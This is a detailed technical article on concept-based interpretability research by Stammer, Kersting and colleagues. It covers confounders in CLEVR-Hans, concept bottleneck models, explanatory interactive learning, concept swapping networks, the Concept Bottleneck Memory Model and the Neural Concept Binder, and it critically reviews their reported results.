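# Concept-based interpretability and disentangled concept learning at hessian.AI

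## Finding and correcting a model that uses the wrong property

Concept-based interpretability explains a model's decisions using concepts, such as "gray" or "cube", instead of pixels or the raw numbers inside a network. Some researchers look for concepts in existing networks, while others build concepts into the model so that every decision passes through values that a person can read and change.

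Wolfgang Stammer, Kristian Kersting and their colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and the Hessian Center for AI (hessian.AI) build models with such concepts inside, mostly for images. Kersting heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab at TU Darmstadt and is founding co-director of hessian.AI, according to the university profile *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*. Stammer did a doctorate in that lab between 2019 and 2025, stayed on briefly as a postdoctoral researcher, and then moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Neuroexplicit Models' *Welcome, Wolfgang Stammer!* (2025) lists that affiliation as of November 2025. Stammer and Kersting still publish together.

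The group uses the word "concept" broadly. In *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), a concept is a label for a set of things that share something, and it can apply to a whole image (a park), an object (a tree) or one property of an object (the color of a bird).

### A gray cube and a right answer

A classifier trained to pick out images containing a large cube and a large cylinder can learn the wrong rule if the large cube is gray in every training image of that class. The intended rule and a rule about gray cubes can both achieve a perfect training score, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. The gray rule fails on new images with red or blue cubes. Gray is a confounder here, a property correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

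The example comes from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021), which calls such failures Clever Hans behavior, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. These failures can be dangerous outside toy scenes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a hospital model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma in the data had received better care and so had done better.

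The usual check is a heat map, which colors each region of an image by how strongly it influenced the prediction. Heat maps catch some confounders. Ross and colleagues put a small gray swatch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The swatch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, and a map of the influential pixels revealed the swatch.

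That works because the swatch occupies its own part of the image. A gray cube's color, shape and size all occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that highlights the cube can't show whether the model uses its color or its shape. Stammer and colleagues demonstrate this with digits whose color gives away the answer in the training set. A plain image network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the heat map covered the digit's strokes, as it should for a model that uses shape. The zero had the same color as the nines in the training set, but a reader could not learn that from the heat map without already knowing the data.

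*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) has a similar case, in which "fur" mattered more than "eye" for the prediction "dog" and the heat map alone did not show this. Its method scores concepts inside a network, so going beyond heat maps does not strictly require a purpose-built model. The Darmstadt group also wanted a place in the model to apply the correction.

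### Bottlenecks, disentanglement and feedback

A concept bottleneck model offers such a place. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as $\hat y = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into values for a list of named concepts and $f$ computes the answer from those values alone. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. In the paper's experiments, models predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from a knee x-ray before grading arthritis, and 112 attributes, such as wing color, from a photograph before identifying a bird's species. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, the error rate rose from 17.5% for a standard network to between 19.9 and 24.3%, depending on the training scheme.

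Because the model computes its answer from the concepts, a user can overwrite a wrong concept value and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It repairs one input at a time. If $f$ relies on gray, changing "gray" to "red" for one image does not change $f$, which will still rely on gray for the next image.

The bottleneck also doesn't help much if the entry for color carries information about shape. Disentanglement means keeping such properties in separate parts of the representation. *Representation Learning* (2012) already recommends disentangling as many factors of variation as possible while discarding little information about the data. Almudévar and Ortega point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) that there is still no agreed definition. One common set of criteria requires that each variable capture at most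 one factor (modularity), that each factor be captured by a single variable (compactness), and that the representation as a whole keep the relevant information (explicitness).

Gray cubes make trouble for these criteria, which assume that the factors vary independently. If the large cubes in the data are nearly all gray, a variable that records only "large cube" still gives away a good deal about color, however cleanly the encoder works. Almudévar and Ortega therefore propose a weaker condition. Once the true value of a variable's own factor is known, the variable should add no information about the others:

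$$I(Z_j;\, \tilde Y_i \mid Y_i) = 0$$

Here $Z_j$ is the variable meant for factor $Y_i$, $\tilde Y_i$ stands for all the other factors, and $I$ is mutual information. A model can fully meet this condition and still base its answers on color. Disentanglement puts gray in a separate entry where a person can find it, but does not stop $f$ from using that entry.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a method for changing $f$. The model presents a prediction with an explanation, the user corrects either one, and the model trains again with the correction. Unlike ordinary interactive training, XIL can address predictions that are right for the wrong reasons, which a label cannot fix because it is already correct. For these cases, Teso and Kersting added counterexamples, which are copies of the input with the irrelevant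 part changed and the label kept the same.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, later described XIL methods by four steps: select an example, explain the prediction, obtain feedback, revise the model. Many methods carry out the revision through the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X)$$

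$L_{\text{pred}}$ grows with wrong answers, $L_{\text{exp}}$ grows as the model's explanation departs from the user's feedback, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

### The 2021 system

People had mostly given feedback on images by marking regions. Stammer and colleagues let them give it in a table instead, with one row per object and one column per property.

The rows come from slot attention, a module introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The module then distributes these vectors over a fixed number of object slots, ten in this system, which start as random vectors. In each round, it computes how well every feature vector matches every slot and normalizes the matches across slots, so that each feature vector's shares sum to one and a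 larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using a weighted average of its features. After three rounds, the slots tend to describe separate objects.

The same small classifier is applied to every slot and predicts the object's shape, size, color, material and position. Since the slots have no fixed order, training has to match them with the labeled objects before it can compute an error. Stammer and colleagues then reduce shape, size and color to one choice each, so that a gray object has a 1 under "gray" and a 0 under every other color.

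A Set Transformer, an attention network for unordered sets, predicts the class from the finished table. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the slot module is $g$ and the Set Transformer is $f$.

To explain a prediction, the system scores each entry of the table by integrated gradients. The method starts from a table of zeros and moves in a straight line to the actual table $z$. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the class output is to entry $j$, and it multiplies the total by the value of the entry:

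$$IG_j(z) = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

The system keeps only the positive scores. For the gray-cube image, the explanation might give high scores to "large", "cube" and "gray" in one row, so the user can see which property the model wrongly uses. The slots' attention weights add a heat map for the relevant rows. Because the starting point is all zeros, an entry of 0 always scores 0, so an explanation can include "gray" but never "not red".

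Feedback has the same form as the explanation. For each image $i$ the user supplies a mask $A_i$ with a 1 for every entry that should count and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i}\sum_{d} \left(A_{id} - \hat e_{id}\right)^2$$

where $\hat e_{id}$ is the score of entry $d$ and $N$ the number of images. If the explanation leans on "gray" and the mask has a 0 there, the loss goes up, and training shifts the Set Transformer's weights until gray scores lower. The general formula also includes a term for feedback on heat maps. Stammer and colleagues did not use it on the concept model, because they assumed that the slot module was nearly perfect.

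Sometimes a user knows only what is wrong. For that case the group borrows the penalty of Ross and colleagues, in which the mask marks forbidden entries instead of relevant ones:

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{d} \left(A_{id}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \hat z_{id}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{ik}\right)^2$$

The penalty is large when a small change in a forbidden entry would change the log probabilities of the classes. A single mask can apply a rule like "never use gray" to every image in the dataset.

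### CLEVR-Hans

For their test, Stammer and colleagues rendered new images with the generator of CLEVR, a benchmark of simple three-dimensional scenes. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes:

- Class 1 is the running example, a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is gray in all training and validation images and has a random color in the test images.
- Class 2 contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is metal in training and validation, and metal or rubber in the test.
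- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no confounder.

CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded, and harder rules. One class requires a small cyan object in front of two red objects, and another requires three spheres in the left half of the image. Each class in either dataset has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The validation images have the same confounders as the training images, but the test images do not, so a high validation score with a low test score suggests that the model relies on a confounder.

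Recent papers still use the benchmark. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which Stammer co-wrote, measures robustness to shortcuts by the gap between validation and test results. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses the same datasets to evaluate a classifier that reasons from stored cases. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) also uses CLEVR-Hans3.

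The accuracies that Stammer and colleagues measured, in percent and averaged over five runs, were these:

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image network with feedback | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Concept model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Concept model with feedback | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

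For the image network, the feedback was the true outlines of the relevant objects. On CLEVR-Hans3, the heat maps improved to cover the right objects, but test accuracy hardly changed, as expected if the problem was color rather than location.

The concept model did better before any feedback, but it still scored 17 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, so a readable table evidently does not stop a model from relying on a confounder. Feedback raised its test accuracy to 91.3%, with a standard deviation of about three points. The corrected model was nearly perfect when the authors replaced the slot module's predictions with the true table, so much of the remaining error came from the slot module misreading objects.

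The results are less clear-cut on CLEVR-Hans7, where feedback on regions improved the image network by 4.8 points and feedback on concepts improved the concept model by 4.0. The paper's claim that visual feedback "fails on CLEVR-Hans" holds only for the smaller dataset. Stammer and colleagues suggest that gray is a weaker clue in the larger dataset because more classes mean more images in which a large gray cube can appear without the cylinder.

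The explanations also improved, with their distance from the true class rules falling by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 54% on CLEVR-Hans7, with the smallest drops in the two classes that require counting. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies because training minimized a closely related distance. Friedrich and colleagues found that XIL methods overfit to the explainer they train with. In one of their digit experiments, a gradient penalty cut the confounder's importance from 23% to zero as measured by gradients, but only from 60% to 32% as measured by LIME, an explainer not used in training.

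### "Never use gray"

In the main experiment, the concept model received the correct rule for every class. The single rule "never use gray" is much closer to what a person might say after looking at a few explanations. With it, test accuracy on class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

These numbers imply that the model got worse on classes 2 and 3. The three classes count equally in the average, so classes 2 and 3 must have averaged about 96% before the rule, since (3 × 81.7 − 53.0) / 2 ≈ 96, and about 83% after it. Class 1 gained some 30 points, while those two classes lost about 26 points combined. Stammer and colleagues report substantial advantages for class 1 and minor ones overall, but do not discuss the drop.

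The results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation for class 1 was 9.6 points without the rule and 8.4 with it, while for the overall average it rose from 3.1 to 6.5. The gain on class 1 is large compared with this variation, but the overall gain of 1.6 points is too small to distinguish from it.

It is unclear why accuracy fell on the other classes, since no class in CLEVR-Hans3 depends on gray and ignoring it should do no harm. The corrected model may have predicted class 1 more often, which would raise accuracy on class 1 images and lower it on the rest. It may also have replaced one wrong reason with another, a risk that Friedrich and colleagues describe for penalties in general. The model can also follow the rule by ignoring the "gray" entry and still detect gray, because a gray object has a 0 under every other color in the table.

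### Who gave the feedback, and who named the concepts

In these experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. It derived the feedback from the true class rules, or from the true object outlines for the image network, so the feedback reflected complete knowledge of the task. Real users would miss things, but Friedrich and colleagues found that on their digit data, incomplete masks worked nearly as well as complete ones for most methods, and the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrections. However, one method also gained 18 points from arbitrary masks, which should have taught it nothing, so an improvement after feedback does not by itself prove that the content of the feedback caused it.

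The concepts also came from people, through the labels used in training. Stammer and colleagues trained the slot module on the original CLEVR images, with labels for each object's shape, size, color, material and position, before applying it to CLEVR-Hans. The table has a column for "gray" because the labels included that color. The program that draws a synthetic scene can produce such labels automatically, but someone has to write them for photographs, and the group's later papers try to learn concepts with fewer labels or none.

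## Learning concepts from paired images and storing corrections

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabeled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent variables with standard normal distributions generate a set of images, $z_1$ for color and $z_2$ for size. Now mix them:

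$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new variables are also independent and standard normal, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be computed from them with simple arithmetic. A generator that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore produce the same images, but changing only the color changes both of its variables. Someone who has only the images can't tell which generator produced them. More generally, the theorem shows that whenever the hidden variables are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that each new variable depends on all the old ones while the joint distribution stays the same.

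Locatello and colleagues do not rule out success in practice, because real images have more structure than an arbitrary generator. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

Pairs of images can provide more supervision than unlabelled images without requiring full labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term match pairing for training data that specify which property two images share but not its value. For example, finding photographs of different people in the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

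Shu and colleagues also proved that if such pairs share a color and a model learns to generate pairs with the same distribution, the model's color variable determines the color, regardless of the other variables. Changing that variable might still change the shape, but having pairs for every property guarantees full disentanglement. The proof covers methods that match the distribution of the pairs. The Darmstadt group adopted the pairing but trained on reconstruction error, so its evidence is experimental.

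### Exchanging the shared property

*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Interactive Concept Swapping Network. Its encoder turns an image into 512 numbers that mix all the properties together. A separate read-out layer for each property (color, shape and size in the experiments) then extracts a vector $\phi_j$ of $Q = 128$ numbers.

Each property has six prototype slots, which are learned vectors $p_j^k$ of the same length that start out random. The network scores how well the read-out vector matches each of them:

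$$s_j^k = \frac{\exp(\phi_j \cdot p_j^k / \sqrt{Q})}{\sum_{l} \exp(\phi_j \cdot p_j^l / \sqrt{Q})}$$

A second softmax, with a temperature $\tau$, sharpens the scores into a code for the property:

$$\Pi_j^k = \frac{\exp(s_j^k / \tau)}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_j^l / \tau)}$$

Suppose one prototype slot scores 0.4 and the other five score 0.12 each. At a temperature of $\tau = 2$, where training begins, the best match gets a value of only 0.19, barely above an equal share. At 0.1 it gets 0.77, and at 0.01 almost 1. Training lowers the temperature in steps to 0.00001, so the network can rearrange its concepts early on but must assign each property to one prototype slot later.

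The three codes together form the concept encoding, 18 numbers from which a decoder redraws the image. Since the final codes do little more than identify a prototype slot, they can't record a particular shade of blue, so the decoder learns to draw a typical one.

Before decoding, the network exchanges the code of the shared property between the two images. Take a small blue pentagon and a large blue circle, which share only their color. With a prime for the circle's codes, the encodings become

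$$y = [\Pi'_{\text{color}}, \Pi_{\text{shape}}, \Pi_{\text{size}}], \qquad y' = [\Pi_{\text{color}}, \Pi'_{\text{shape}}, \Pi'_{\text{size}}]$$

and the decoder has to draw the pentagon with the circle's color code. If color codes hold nothing but color, this does no harm. But suppose the decoder has come to read an object's size from its color code. It will now draw the pentagon too large and the circle too small, and the loss goes up. That loss is just the squared difference between the two images of a pair, $x$ and $x'$, and their reconstructions, $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$, averaged over the $N$ pairs in a batch:

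$$L = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert x' - \hat x' \rVert^2 \right)$$

This pair doesn't keep color out of the shape code, because both objects are blue and their shape codes aren't exchanged. Keeping color out requires pairs with the same shape and different colors. The exchange also doesn't prevent two prototype slots from both representing blue, since the decoder can learn to produce blue from either.

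### Colored shapes

Stammer and colleagues tested the network on Elementary Concept Reasoning, a dataset they made for the purpose. Each image shows one flat shape centered on a plain background. Four shapes, four colors and two sizes give 32 combinations, and the colors vary in shade. The dataset has 5,000 training pairs, in which the two images share one or two properties, and 2,000 validation images.

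The researchers tested what the encodings contained by training two simple classifiers, or probes, to predict the combination from the encoding. They compared the network with variational autoencoders, which also compress and redraw images but encode each one as a probability distribution. The variational autoencoders that used pairs averaged the two distributions for the shared property instead of exchanging them. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

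| Model | Information used in training | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | images only | 88.98 | 73.86 |
| Variational autoencoder | pairs, shared property unknown | 63.39 | 74.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | pairs, shared property known | 97.28 | 97.88 |
| Same, with categorical codes | pairs, shared property known | 74.79 | 91.17 |
| Swapping network | pairs, shared property known | 99.92 | 99.87 |
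| Swapping network after feedback | the same, plus simulated feedback | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Swapping network with averaging | pairs, shared property known | 68.84 | 68.81 |

The swapping network beat the best of the models that had the same information by only two or three points. The comparison was also not quite even, because the swapping network trained for 8,000 passes through the data, while the autoencoders trained for 2,000.

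When the researchers replaced the exchange with averaging, decision-tree accuracy fell to 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 39.4 points, which suggests that some runs worked and others failed badly. But the categorical autoencoder did worse with the exchange (60.9%) than with averaging (74.8%).

A good probe score shows that the encoding contains the information, but an encoding that mixes properties together could score just as well. Stammer and colleagues therefore also measured how much the code for a property varied among images with the same value, such as all the blue ones. The swapping network's codes varied much less than those of the other models. Together with the high probe scores, this is decent evidence that the network encoded the properties separately. Low variance alone would be weak evidence, because a network that gave every image the same code would have no variance.

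### Merging, separating and adding concepts

A user can inspect the learned concepts by checking whether images that the network groups under the same code have something in common, or by viewing a typical example that the decoder generates for a prototype slot. Corrections then enter the training loss, as in explanatory interactive learning, but they act directly on the codes rather than on an explanation computed from them.

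If two prototype slots both represent blue, the user can merge them by forbidding one. This adds the average of $(\Pi_j^k)^2$ over the images to the loss, a term that is zero only when the network never uses the forbidden slot. If one slot covers both circles and pentagons, the user can separate them by assigning the pentagons to an empty slot, which adds the average of $(\Pi_j^k - 1)^2$ over the pentagon images to the loss.

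The same method can add new concepts. To add the half-circle, a shape absent from the first round of training, the user assigned it one of the spare prototype slots for shape. Training also continued on old images so that the network would not lose the earlier concepts. Adding a whole new property takes more preparation. In one version of the data, about half the objects had white spots. The first round of training on this version included an extra read-out without prototype slots, which could capture whatever the pairs did not cover. The researchers later replaced it with a regular read-out and six new prototype slots, froze everything else and trained on pairs that illustrated the spots. Probe accuracy rose in both cases.

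The research team acted as the user. They looked at one example of each of the 32 combinations, noted which prototype slots the network rarely used for a concept, and forbade those slots. In two runs they also separated pentagons from circles, using the true labels to find the pentagons.

Feedback raised decision-tree accuracy from 99.92% to 100%. The variance of the codes also fell to nearly zero, which is a more useful sign that the revisions worked, because accuracy had so little room to improve. These images are too simple to show how much feedback would help a network that had learned its concepts badly.

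The high starting score is also a little odd. If circles and pentagons had received identical encodings in two of the five runs, a probe could have reached only about 75% in those runs, assuming the shapes were equally common, and about 90% on average across all five. So the encodings must have differed somewhere. Perhaps the two shapes shared a prototype slot only some of the time, or perhaps the codes for color or size also carried information about shape, which a user who looked only at the shape code would have missed.

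Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction error may be too crude for fine-grained concepts, that lowering the temperature too early can spoil the result, and that complex scenes would need another module to pick out the objects first.

### Keeping corrections in a memory

These revisions last because they involve retraining the network. An intervention on a concept bottleneck model corrects the model on one input and is then lost. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) proposed the Concept Bottleneck Memory Model, which reuses interventions without retraining. The memory model addresses errors in the concepts themselves, whereas the feedback on CLEVR-Hans addressed a model's wrong use of correct concepts.

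When a user corrects an image, the model stores two things: the internal encoding of the image, taken just before the layer that predicts the concepts, and the corrected concept values. For a new image it computes the distance from the new encoding $\hat x_e$ to the nearest stored mistake $x_e$ and reuses the correction if

$$\lVert \hat x_e - x_e \rVert \le t_d$$

Otherwise it predicts as usual. With a larger threshold $t_d$, it reuses corrections more often but is also more likely to apply one where it does not belong, so the researchers look for the largest value that does not reduce accuracy on data with known answers.

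They compared the memory with fine-tuning, which means training the original model further on the same corrected data. Two of the tests used handwritten digits, with the digit as the concept and "odd" or "even" as the answer. Class accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits with few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
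| Digits with color as a confounder | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

In the bird test, the researchers filled the memory with corrections for the ordinary test photographs, then tested the model on blurred, recolored or otherwise altered copies of the same photographs. The model only had to recognize a picture it had a correction for, which is easier than applying a correction to a different bird. Even so, the result with memory had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across the kinds of alteration, more than the average gain.

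Stored corrections worked well when the model reused them, raising accuracy on the affected bird photographs from 5.0% to 88.7%. But it reused them on only about 289 bird photographs on average, roughly one in twenty. Across the three tests, 64% to 87% of the original model's mistakes received no stored correction. Steinmann and colleagues deliberately made the model cautious about reusing corrections, and it applied them to at most about 3% of the images it already had right.

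Fine-tuning beat the memory in two of the three comparisons, by 13 points on the colored digits. However, adding a correction to the memory needs no training, and people can look through the stored corrections and delete any that turn out to be wrong. Removing a correction from a fine-tuned network's weights is much harder. The memory's saving in training was modest in these tests. After a single pass of fine-tuning, the model scored 67.4% on birds and 70.6% on colored digits, below the memory on both, but ten passes on birds and five on digits were enough to overtake it. Being able to undo corrections seems a better argument for the memory, though the researchers did not test this. They regard the two methods as complementary.

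The memory can also flag likely mistakes for a user to check. It flags a new image if the image's encoding is close to those of enough stored mistakes. The usual alternative is to flag predictions in which the model has low confidence, but a model that relies on a confounder can be confidently wrong. On the colored digits, the memory scored 83.4% and the confidence method 65.7%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. On birds with a colored patch in the corner that identified the species during training, the scores were 85.1% and 77.4%. Both methods had a small number of images without the confounder to learn from. Without confounders, the two methods scored about the same except on the standard digit data. The mistakes there were few and unlike one another, and the memory scored 64.6% against 93.3% for the confidence method.

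Better detection did not lead to much better answers. After simulated users corrected the flagged images of colored digits, the memory achieved 89.7% of the possible improvement and the confidence method 87.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), from another group, describes a model in which one correction can fix several related errors within a single image, because it acts on a prototype that carries several concepts. These corrections helped most on birds, whose concepts are strongly correlated, and only modestly on faces.

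### Corrections from labels and from people

Steinmann and colleagues took all their corrections from the datasets' labels. For the bird data, this makes an intervention more powerful than a person's would be. The original labels are noisy, so researchers usually give every image of a species the values that most images of that species have. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the data. A black tern with white underparts is still labelled as having black ones, so a user who truthfully entered white could make the prediction worse. Because the labels describe the species rather than the photograph, correcting every concept with them unsurprisingly brought the error on birds down to zero.

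Simulated users also don't tire of making corrections, as people might. The bird model has 112 concepts, and Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections per image to halve the error when they picked concepts at random, but 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied how people correct concepts in practice. In two studies with 705 participants in total, some participants could change any of six concepts while they told two species of sparrow apart or sorted fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. About a third of those who could intervene never did. Participants classified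 sparrows correctly 88% of the time when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. The email task showed no such difference.

Mistakes in the corrections can cancel most of the benefit of correcting a model's concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Without corrections, a standard concept bottleneck model classified drawings of robots with 84.5% accuracy. Correcting every uncertain concept raised accuracy to 92.0% with perfect answers, but only to 86.0% with the expert's. Limiting the expert to one correction per robot raised it to 88.6%.

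A memory would make such errors last longer, because it would reapply a wrong correction to similar images until someone deleted it. Steinmann and colleagues mention this danger when discussing malicious users and note that people can inspect the memory for bad entries, but their experiments did not include such entries.

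## The Neural Concept Binder: learning and editing concepts without labels

*Neural Concept Binder*, by Stammer, Antonia Wüst, David Steinmann and Kersting, introduces a system of the same name that learns concepts without labels or pairs. The system learns to encode images, then groups similar encodings into concepts. A person then has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues still applies, so nothing guarantees that a person would recognize the groups. A method that looks for independent factors may also miss concepts that people use but that tend to occur together, such as "apple" and "red". *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this example and keeps some supervision to steer its model toward the intended concepts. The Binder instead makes concepts easy to edit after training.

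### From a purple sphere to a list of symbols

Suppose an image shows a purple sphere among other objects. Slot attention gives each object its own slot, as in the 2021 system. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) extended this method by dividing each slot into several blocks, ideally one for each property. The Neural Concept Binder uses that paper's encoder, SysBinder.

In each round of attention, SysBinder collects the image features that belong to the sphere and cuts the resulting vector into equal segments, one per block. A small recurrent network for each block updates it from its own segment. SysBinder then replaces the block with a weighted mixture of learned vectors:

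$$s_{n,m} \leftarrow \text{softmax}\left(\frac{s_{n,m}\, C_m^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) C_m$$

Here $s_{n,m}$ is block $m$ of slot $n$, $d$ is the block's length, and the rows of $C_m$ are the learned vectors for that block. Every object in every image shares the same $C_m$. A decoder redraws the image from all the blocks, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

The mixture limits what a block can hold, which encourages blocks to specialize. When Singh and colleagues removed this step, the slots contained as much information as before but separated the properties much less neatly. The number of blocks also mattered. On CLEVR-Easy, a simplified version of CLEVR in which only shape, color and position vary, four blocks worked poorly and eight worked better. After training, the researchers could exchange the colors of two objects by swapping their color blocks and decoding the result. They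 still described the absolute performance as "far from perfect".

At this point the sphere's color is a vector of continuous numbers. The swapping network of 2021 produced discrete codes by lowering a temperature during training, and "Neural Concept Binder" tried the same with SysBinder. A very low temperature from the start produced encodings that did no better than guessing. Lowering it in steps worked better, but results varied widely between runs. The Binder therefore leaves the trained encoder continuous and derives symbols from it afterwards.

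To do this, the researchers encode a set of images that each show one object, and cluster the encodings of each block separately with HDBSCAN. This algorithm looks for dense groups of points and determines the number of groups itself. For each cluster, the Binder stores the average encoding and several typical members, all with the same symbol. When a new image arrives, it finds the stored encoding nearest to each block and reads off the symbol:

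$$c_i^j = v_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l\; d(\text{enc}_l^j,\, z_i^j)$$

In this formula, $z_i^j$ is block $j$ of object $i$, $\text{enc}_l^j$ is a stored encoding for that block, $v_l$ is that encoding's symbol, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance. Each symbol combines a letter for the block with a number for the cluster, so the purple sphere might become B1 for shape and H9 for color, plus one symbol for each remaining block.

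On the full CLEVR data, this reduces 2,048 numbers per object to at most 16 symbols. Unlike the memory of stored corrections, retrieval has no distance limit, so an object that resembles none of the stored examples still gets a full set of symbols.

Most blocks had at most 50 concepts on CLEVR and at most 20 on CLEVR-Easy, but a few had far more. Some of these blocks held little useful information, and others encoded position, which varies continuously and has no natural clusters.

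### Inspecting and editing the concepts

A person can inspect the concepts in four ways:

- **Examples.** The Binder shows stored members of a concept or finds other images that belong to it. In one model trained on CLEVR-Easy, a block had three clear shape concepts and one ambiguous one. Another block held colors, with two separate concepts for purple.
- **Comparison.** Examples of two concepts side by side can help explain why an object received one and not the other.
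- **"What if" images.** The Binder replaces one block of an object with a stored encoding from another concept and decodes the result. Swapping the shape block should change the shape and leave everything else alone. Swapping in an example of the same concept should change nothing.
- **Similarity.** Distances between stored encodings show which concepts the encoder treats as close. If two concepts look very different to a person but are close together, the fault probably lies in the encoder.

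The first three edits change only the stored examples. Merging the two purples gives them the same symbol. Deleting a concept removes its stored encodings, so the model assigns its objects to the nearest remaining concept. A person can also add examples to an existing concept or create a new concept. These edits don't require retraining the encoder, which took about 108 GPU hours to train, but a classifier that uses the symbols may need retraining.

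An edit to the stored examples can only use information the encoder has kept. In a test with one trained model, the researchers simulated a user who needed the concepts "left" and "right". The simulated user either sorted a block's many position concepts into two groups or replaced them all with chosen examples of each side. Both edits worked because the continuous block already recorded position. If the encoder mixes properties or misses one, a user can try the fourth kind of edit, which is to retrain the encoder with feedback. The researchers did not test this, since earlier work had covered similar methods.

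### What the symbols preserve

To test how much information the symbols retain, the researchers trained decision trees to predict an object's shape, color, size and material from its encoding. These are the average accuracies on CLEVR, in percent, for different numbers of training examples:

| Encoding | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous | 98.9 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 79.1 |
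| SysBinder, nearest learned vector | 86.2 | 81.1 | 61.7 | 49.8 |
| SysBinder, temperature lowered in steps | 88.9 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 97.3 | 96.8 | 94.7 | 88.6 |

With 2,000 examples, classifiers using the symbols scored less than two points below those using the continuous encoding. With 20, they scored more than nine points higher, although the standard deviations over three runs were 4.7 and 8.8 points. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of classifier. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, which suits a short list of symbols better than 2,048 numbers.

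The clustering method matters most when labels are scarce. K-means, a simpler algorithm than HDBSCAN, gave the same accuracy with 2,000 examples but only 73.5% with 20. With 20 examples, HDBSCAN's default settings gave 90.5%, slightly more than the settings the researchers had chosen by automatic search.

High accuracy also doesn't show that each property has its own block, because a decision tree can combine evidence from several blocks. The classifier explanations below suggest that color and size were each spread across multiple blocks.

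### Sudoku with objects for digits

CLEVR-Sudoku is a harder test because small errors add up. The researchers replaced each given digit in a Sudoku grid with a picture of an object. In one puzzle, every 1 is a yellow sphere. The CLEVR-Easy version defines digits by shape and color, and the full CLEVR version also uses size and material. Each puzzle comes with up to ten example pictures per digit. According to the dataset description *CLEVR-Sudoku*, each puzzle has exactly one solution.

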